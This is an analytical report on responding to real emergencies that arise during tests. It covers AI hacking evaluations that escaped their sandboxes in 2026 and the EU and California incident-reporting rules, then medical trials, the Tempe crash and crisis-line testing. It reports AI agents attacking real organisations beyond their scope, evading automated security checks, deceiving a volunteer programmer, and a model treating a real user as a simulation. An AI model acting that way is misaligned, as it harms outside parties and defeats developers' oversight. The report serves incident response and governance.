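Security testers use deconfliction to avoid this kind of confusion, which means checking whether suspicious activity comes from a known test or a real attacker. Banks have an especially formal version under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018. Hired testers attack a financial firm's live systems without warning the staff who defend them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since required firms selected by regulators to undergo similar tests, normally at least once every three years. The attack phase lasts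 at least twelve weeks.

During those weeks a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, as do its top managers, the testers and the supervising authority. When the defenders notice something, events go roughly like this:

1. The defenders investigate as they would for any attack and report it to their superiors.
2. The report reaches a member of the control team.
3. The control team compares the time, the source and the affected machine with the testers' log.
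4. If they match, the control team keeps the response from escalating, for example by stopping a manager from calling the police. The defenders may still not learn that it was a test.
5. If they don't match, the control team treats the activity as a real attack.

DORA's detailed rules let the head of the control team suspend a test that threatens to damage data or disrupt important services at the firm or its suppliers. A real attack during a test would be a good reason to suspend it, because the defenders would otherwise have to distinguish the attackers' activity from the testers' in the same logs.

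All this works because the control team belongs to the organisation under attack. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test and employed nobody who knew of one, so a laboratory's control team would have to answer questions from strangers. A bank can relax when its control team recognises an attack as a test, because the testers are working within agreed limits. But the victim of an escaped test should keep responding even after the laboratory recognises the test as its own, because the test has already gone beyond its limits.

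### What a laboratory would need

A laboratory needs someone to answer its phone line for outsiders at all hours, since nearly half of the recorded activity against Hugging Face fell on a Saturday. That person should be able to order the test stopped. Victims may not know which laboratory to call, so the large developers could share one number and pass each enquiry to all of them.

Staff can trace a call to a run by looking up the time and address in the gateway's log. In July this would not have been enough, because the agents attacked Hugging Face through somebody else's machine. Staff would also have had to search for account names, file names and any credentials the run had used.

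Until a laboratory can reliably recognise its own escaped tests, its denial is weak evidence. Suppose Hugging Face had thought there was a 20% chance that the attack came from a particular laboratory's test. If that laboratory could recognise only half of its escaped tests, a denial would have lowered the chance only to about 11% (10 ÷ 90). OpenAI would probably have given such a denial in good faith when it got in touch as a customer on 17 July.

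The laboratory should send a first notice as soon as it has evidence that a run touched somebody else's system, without waiting to learn why or how badly. DORA's rules for reporting major computer incidents to regulators are a useful model. A firm sends an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report. Some early notices will be wrong and waste a few hours of the recipient's time, but a late notice can waste more, as when Hugging Face worked for a week without OpenAI's records.

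For run R-4127, a first notice might read:

```text
REAL SECURITY INCIDENT: FIRST NOTICE
6 December 2026, 03:10 UTC

What happened: at 02:14 UTC an AI agent that we were testing uploaded
data to your server at 203.0.113.40. We had not authorised this.

What we don't know: whether the agent got into the server, read or
changed anything, or left a program running.

What we have done: cut the agent's connection and frozen its machine.

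What to look for: connections from 198.51.100.7 after 20:00 UTC
yesterday. The agent may also have used other addresses.

What we suggest: respond as you would to any intrusion. Keep your
logs, and replace any passwords stored on the server.

What we can send you: the agent's commands, the files it uploaded
and any of your data that we find.

Contact: our 24-hour incident desk, quoting R-4127. Please take the
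number from our website and not from this message.

Next update: 07:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing more.
```

An unexpected message about a break-in looks a lot like fraud, so the recipient should find the laboratory's phone number independently. The laboratory should also telephone if it can. By 12 July, OpenAI's agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a notice posted there.

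The list of affected data should follow quickly, because the victim may have legal duties. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model downloaded a real company's user data. If that law covers such a company, a call from the laboratory may start the 72 hours, and the company will need the laboratory's records to report the breach.

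### How long the notices took in 2026

| Laboratory | Activity began | Laboratory identified it | Laboratory told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before it published its report; no date given |

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have notified affected organisations promptly once they identified an incident, but Hugging Face still waited nine days from the start of the activity, and whoever Anthropic's model attacked in April waited about three months. Anthropic could not have told anyone affected by its fourth incident, in January, until it discovered what had happened in August. Most of the delay came before the laboratories knew there was anybody to notify, so better monitoring would shorten it more than quicker notification would.

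Anthropic's three days ran from a Friday to a Monday, going by the dates in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and it notified its evaluation partner at the same time. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it announced the incidents, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. When a victim doesn't answer, a laboratory could try the company that hosts the victim's servers or the national computer emergency team.

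AISI told GitHub, which could reach its own users, what the agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the GitHub users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

Irregular, which built Anthropic's evaluations, reported a similar incident with an OpenAI model on 29 July. The model had mistaken a real website for a fictional target of the same name. Noqta (2026) reports that Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected, but not how long this took.

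Software makers tend to hear sooner, perhaps because security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to them. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover. OpenAI now plans to agree in advance who decides on notices to affected parties "where appropriate". A better default would be to notify them unless somebody senior records a reason not to.

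### What EU law requires

The provisions of the EU's AI Act discussed here, and California's SB 53, require reports to public authorities, but none of them requires a laboratory to notify an organisation attacked by its model.

Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. The developer needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. If there is a serious incident, the developer must report it to the national authority under Article 73 and either mitigate the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has done so.

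A hacking evaluation that escapes doesn't fit this article well. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes such testing as involving human participants and prior approval. OpenAI had not planned a test on Hugging Face or sought approval for one.

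Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first, so uncertainty about the cause does not excuse a failure to report. But a general-purpose model being tested for its hacking ability is not normally a high-risk system under the Act.

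Article 55 is more relevant because it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, turns "undue delay" into numbers.

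| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. If the code applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it.

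OpenAI has filed at least one report, about the German wiki that its agents took over and used as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not give its date, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the standard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents made roughly 18,000 posts over two months but stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and none of the code's categories clearly covers such an incident. OpenAI has called for industry standards on reporting these events and promised its own disclosure framework.

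### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

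The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied each condition to the Hugging Face breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

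They were unsure about deception because nothing published by July showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence has since come from the METR and Redwood Research investigation, which found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

KQED reads the exclusion for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably doesn't, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability and wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. The wording favours their view, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and a hacking test isn't designed to do that.

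An alignment evaluation would be a harder case. Suppose evaluators test whether a model will deceive its developer, and the model does so by reaching a real server. The deception is then both what they were testing for and part of a real emergency. The clause doesn't specify whether the context of an evaluation ends when the model leaves the evaluation's scope.

The condition about catastrophe is probably the hardest to meet. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July breach fell far below that, so a developer would have to conclude that the breach had made such an event materially more likely. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which favours reporting.

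The clause covers deception of the developer, so it probably would not apply to AISI's incident, in which the agent deceived a volunteer programmer.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may not know whether these conditions apply until somebody has investigated, and the report is meant to prompt that investigation. They want companies to report unexpected events and security failures before anyone is harmed. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, they would accept a simple notice at first. They also think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines. That seems reasonable for a report to a state office, but a victim that still has an intruder's program on its servers needs to be told immediately.

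Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, who warns that stricter rules might discourage companies from reporting voluntarily if the rules are badly designed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to go further and make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Both positions are compatible with a short compulsory notice that carries no penalty for being wrong.

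### The dispute over the research exemption

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach at Hugging Face probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and Article 55 also depends on a model being on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. Küsters calls the gap structural, because the most demanding evaluations take place before release, and recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from them.

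Others think the exemption ends when a test starts affecting the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act's definition of such testing describes planned tests, so this argument has the same weakness as applying Article 60.

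The Commission instead argues that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and it intends to decide case by case. Apollo Research similarly argues that the Act can apply to models a company uses only internally, though it acknowledges uncertainty about general-purpose models. Some OpenAI staff were already using the internal model for research, which supports this argument. But OpenAI could instead rely on the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

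The exemption is hardest to defend for models that were already on sale. A GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers, and GPT-5.6 was on sale by the time OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI could reply that it had tested a version without the usual safeguards. But the exemption depends on when a model reaches the market, and removing a released model's safeguards doesn't obviously make it unreleased.

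Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the broad reading of the exemption is right. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, doubts that the AI Office could do much more than impose fines either way. Article 93 does let the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

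The Commission may soon have to take a position. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office asked the most advanced developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't escape. It also asked whether the two companies' breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

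By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission had only sent its requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

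## Trials with real patients, users and road traffic

Trials of therapy chatbots, medical AI and self-driving cars involve real people from the start, whereas a hacking evaluation affects strangers only when it goes wrong. Since staff in these trials already know that an emergency is real, they have to decide when it matters more than the trial and how stepping in would harm the trial.

### Therapy chatbots

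Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained to deliver therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The control group had 104 people, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), which leaves 106 who used the chatbot for four weeks.

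Staff read every message to and from Therabot in near real time, whether or not software had flagged it. Nick Jacobson, the lead developer, told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the software also graded the risk. It separated a stated intention to die soon from thoughts of death with no intention of acting, which are common among psychiatric patients. When it detected a high risk, three things happened at once:

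- A red button flashed in the app, offering to connect the participant to 911, the 988 crisis line or a text service.
- The software paged the research team, and one of them called or texted the participant to assess the danger and arrange more care if necessary.
- The chatbot kept talking, even if the participant ignored the button and refused the call.

Many commercial chatbots at the time ended the conversation instead. Jacobson argued that someone who won't speak to a crisis service shouldn't also lose the one source of help they are willing to use.

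Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies. That is about one safety intervention for every seven people with access to the chatbot, though some people may have needed more than one. The trial continued throughout the emergency response.

Clinicians monitored Therabot's trial, which protected participants but makes the results harder to interpret. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that depression symptoms fell by about 51% among Therabot's users, but this doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be without clinicians watching. Therabot had the closest supervision of the chatbots reviewed in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during use. Jacobson expects his later trials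 to rely more on software to spot the risk.

A newer study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), suggests that detecting suicide risk may be easier than reaching the person at risk. It followed two groups of people using Sona, a wellness chatbot. In the first group, alerts came only from a questionnaire item about thoughts of death or self-harm. In the second, software also looked for signs of risk in conversations.

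| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time before a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly to the 91 of July's 284 alerts where the records show how long they took, but most of the people they tried to reach didn't answer. Texting helped, and accounted for 28 of that month's 98 successful contacts.

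Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments in the July group, and only one found current suicidal thoughts. That person had also triggered an alert a month earlier and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. This time the person answered a text and described concrete plans, but refused to make a safety plan. The clinician tried the person's emergency contact without success, then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When police visited, the person denied any intention of suicide and was not taken to hospital. This is only one case, but it is a good reason not to treat an unanswered call as reassuring.

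The study also shows how a trial's schedule can leave gaps. The researchers gave the questionnaire only when clinicians were on duty, which in July meant 24 hours a day, five days a week, but they couldn't schedule what people told the chatbot. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend, compared with three of the 234 from the questionnaire. The software also read each conversation only after it had ended, so the 11.5 minutes excludes any time the person spent talking after first mentioning suicide.

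More than half of the people clinicians never reached in July later used the chatbot again. When a clinician can't reach someone by phone, a message inside the app might work better.

Several of the seven people interviewed were surprised to hear from a human, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. "I didn't think you guys would actually do it," one told the researchers. Another hesitated to give an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly. Participants suggested a plain warning at sign-up, separate from the terms of service.

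### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a medical AI runs on data from current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes one designed for a 42-bed intensive care unit at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model reads signals from bedside monitors and estimates the risk that a child's condition is getting worse. The researchers planned to run the trial for six months and include up to 1,200 children.

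The estimates are checked by medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients while taking part in the study. A trainee goes to a child's bed, scans a code and records a judgement of the risk before the screen shows the model's estimate, which the trainee can correct. So somebody with medical training may be a few feet from the child when they read a warning from the model.

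The argument for speaking up is that the warning might be right and the treating team might not know. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A silent trial can withhold information that doctors could have acted on, which makes the trial harder to justify under the usual standards of consent and equipoise, the principle that researchers should be genuinely uncertain which group of patients will do better.

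The first of three arguments for staying silent is that intervening spoils the measurement. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a cardiac arrest, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records because no arrest followed it. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in old hospital records when clinicians spotted the danger themselves.

The second argument is that acting on the model's warnings would remove one of the justifications for running the trial without asking each family for consent. The hospital's ethics board allowed this partly because the trial would not change anybody's care. MGH AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when an AI trial may affect clinical decisions.

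Finally, the model may be wrong, and the purpose of the trial is to find out. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. It scored 0.90 on earlier data but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing, so doctors could not have relied on its first warnings. The researchers traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

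The value of a warning therefore depends on the model's accuracy, which nobody knows at the start. Suppose one check in 200 involves a child who is deteriorating unnoticed. If the model flags 80% of those children and 10% of the others, about 4% of its warnings are right. If it flags children at random, only 0.5% of its warnings are right. A doctor could reasonably take a quick look at the child in the first case, but in the second the warning adds no information.

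Hospitals have no agreed rule for when to intervene during a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines, and that an international project, CANAIRI, is working on some. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) says one use of a silent trial is to choose the risk thresholds for later use. Researchers therefore can't simply use those thresholds to decide when to intervene during the trial.

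Some hospitals avoid the problem by having staff act on the model's alarms during the trial instead of running it silently. In a study by Escobar and colleagues, which Tonekaboni and colleagues describe, nurses watched a model's alarms remotely and passed the serious ones to rapid-response teams, and fewer patients died. This is a good way to test whether a warning system helps patients, but not how the model performs by itself.

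For a trial that does need to be silent, researchers could agree on these rules with the ethics board beforehand:

- A trainee who thinks a child is in danger before seeing the model's estimate tells the treating team, as on any other day. The Toronto design already records this judgement first, so there's no doubt about where the concern came from.
- If the model's warning leads a trainee to notice something that can be checked at once, such as a loose breathing tube, the trainee reports what they saw and leaves out the model's score.
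- If the warning is only a prediction and the child looks well, the trainee stays silent. An independent committee reviews the results partway through and can end the silence for everyone if the model has proved accurate.
- The researchers record every intervention and report the results with and without those patients.

A few interventions need not ruin the trial. Suppose the model flags 60 children and trainees intervene for six of them, none of whom then deteriorates. If 30 of the other 54 warnings were right, the share of all 60 that were right is between 50% (if all six were false alarms) and 60% (if all six were right). Most hospitals could make a decision with a range that narrow, and the lost precision seems acceptable in exchange for helping a child who needed it.

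### The Tempe crash

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was also silent by design, though for a different reason. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing a self-driving system on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

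| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay, with no alert |
| 1 | The driver looked up |
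| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been. It could therefore track her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

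Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The company worried that the system would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist, so the delay gave the system time to check and the driver time to take over. But the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The alert came so late that when the driver took the wheel, she was probably reacting to what she had seen rather than to the alert.

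Uber had a sensible reason to delay braking, because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash, but that reason didn't apply to the alert. False alerts are annoying, and too many would teach drivers to ignore them, but they can't cause a rear-end collision. The system could have sounded an alert 1.2 seconds before impact and still waited to brake. Even that might have been too late for a driver who was looking down, so a useful warning would have had to come earlier, when a collision was less certain.

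The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the driver's distraction, not the delay. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. But Uber relied on the driver as its main protection in an emergency without doing enough to keep her attentive. It had also turned off the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made both available during tests and let its own system brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when a collision was unavoidable.

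### Drills on working hospital wards

Hospital staff practise emergencies on the wards where they work, often without warning and with a mannequin as the patient. These drills can reveal problems that drills in a training room would not, but they use staff, rooms and equipment that a real patient may need.

Organisers therefore decide beforehand what will make them cancel. *Design of simulation-based medical education* lists a heavy patient load and a shortage of staff as reasons to cancel, and reports that hospitals cancelled between 28% and 67% of unannounced drills. At those rates, a ward has to schedule about 17 to 36 drills a year to complete 12. Extra staff should also cover for anyone who takes part.

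Canadian emergency departments have similar "no-go" criteria, according to *Uncovering success stories*, and some organisers go through a checklist before each session. They choose quieter times, keep another room in reserve in case a real patient needs the resuscitation bay, and let participants leave when they have to. *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* describes a maternity unit that kept its drills to 15 or 20 minutes, including setting up and discussing the results.

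These rules protect patients, but if organisers cancel drills on the busiest days, nearly all their results come from quieter ones, when staff are most likely to do well. Hospitals should probably record why they cancelled each drill, and be cautious about assuming that a team that did well on a quiet day would cope on a busy one.

*Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* lists hazards that a drill itself can create, including simulated drugs that could reach a real patient and misuse of the hospital's emergency response system. A drill that summons the cardiac arrest team leaves the rest of the hospital without it for a few minutes. If a second call comes during that time, the team may assume it is part of the drill.

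To prevent that mistake, staff need a phrase that isn't also used in the drill, which rules out "cardiac arrest". "Real-world emergency", the phrase from American disaster exercises, would suit a ward because it needs no explanation. The caller should add the patient's location: "Real-world emergency, bed 12, stop the drill." Everyone in the drill then knows that a real patient in bed 12 needs help and that they can leave the mannequin. Before the organisers leave, they should remove any simulated drugs.

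### Testers who pose as people in crisis

Testers sometimes pretend to be suicidal to find out how crisis services and chatbots respond. In 2025 Hepburn sent several chatbots a sentence from a sample Therabot conversation, about feeling overwhelmed and having thoughts of not wanting to be here. ChatGPT and Claude gave details of a crisis line and asked a follow-up question. The sentence did not trigger the safeguard on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. That safeguard seemed to depend on particular words. The test worked because nothing in the message distinguished her from a real user.

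Faking a crisis to a human service can do more harm. A false call occupies a counsellor someone else may need, and it could bring police to the tester's door. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026), which covers the US crisis line, tells counsellors to work with the caller and consider every alternative before requesting emergency services. A tester who plays someone in immediate danger and refuses all help leaves the counsellor few alternatives to requesting them.

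Evaluators often don't need to stage an emergency. Evaluators of crisis lines have generally listened to live or recorded calls from real people, according to RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*. Developers can test their software on written conversations that experts have already classified. When Glasner and colleagues did this, Sona's software flagged all 58 conversations that showed active suicidal thinking and only two of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis.

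Simulated users can also test how a chatbot responds to a crisis, but only if they mention the crisis. The evaluation in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* used simulated users, some of whom had suicidal thoughts written into their profiles. None of them mentioned those thoughts in any of the 48 sessions, so the chatbot's crisis procedure never ran. Experts gave 44 of the sessions the highest safety score, but those scores are not evidence of how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

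If a tester does have to contact a live service, the service can tell the test from a real call in much the same way as a bank's control team does:

1. The tester registers the time, the phone number or account, and the story with a supervisor.
2. The counsellor, who doesn't know about the test, responds as usual.
3. Before anyone sends emergency services, the supervisor checks the register. The check should take seconds, and if there is no match the response continues without delay.
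4. If there is a match, the supervisor contacts the tester through a number agreed beforehand, confirms that they are safe and ends the test.

The fourth step is necessary because testers can become distressed too, and a matching phone number doesn't show that a tester is well. A chatbot that pages clinicians needs the same register, which should be accessible to the people who answer the pages but not to the chatbot.

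Counsellors shouldn't try to spot testers themselves. A real caller may sound rehearsed, or say "I'm only testing this" to find out whether the service is safe to confide in. Suppose 19 out of 20 calls that sound like tests are tests. A counsellor who cuts all 20 short saves time on 19 but abandons one person who needed help. Giving a tester a full response takes only perhaps half an hour, and it lets the tester measure what they called to measure.

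The same rule should apply to chatbots. A model that has learned to recognise evaluations may decide that a distressed user is probably a tester, much as Mythos 5 decided that a real programmer was simulated. Its developers should train it to give that user the same help either way.
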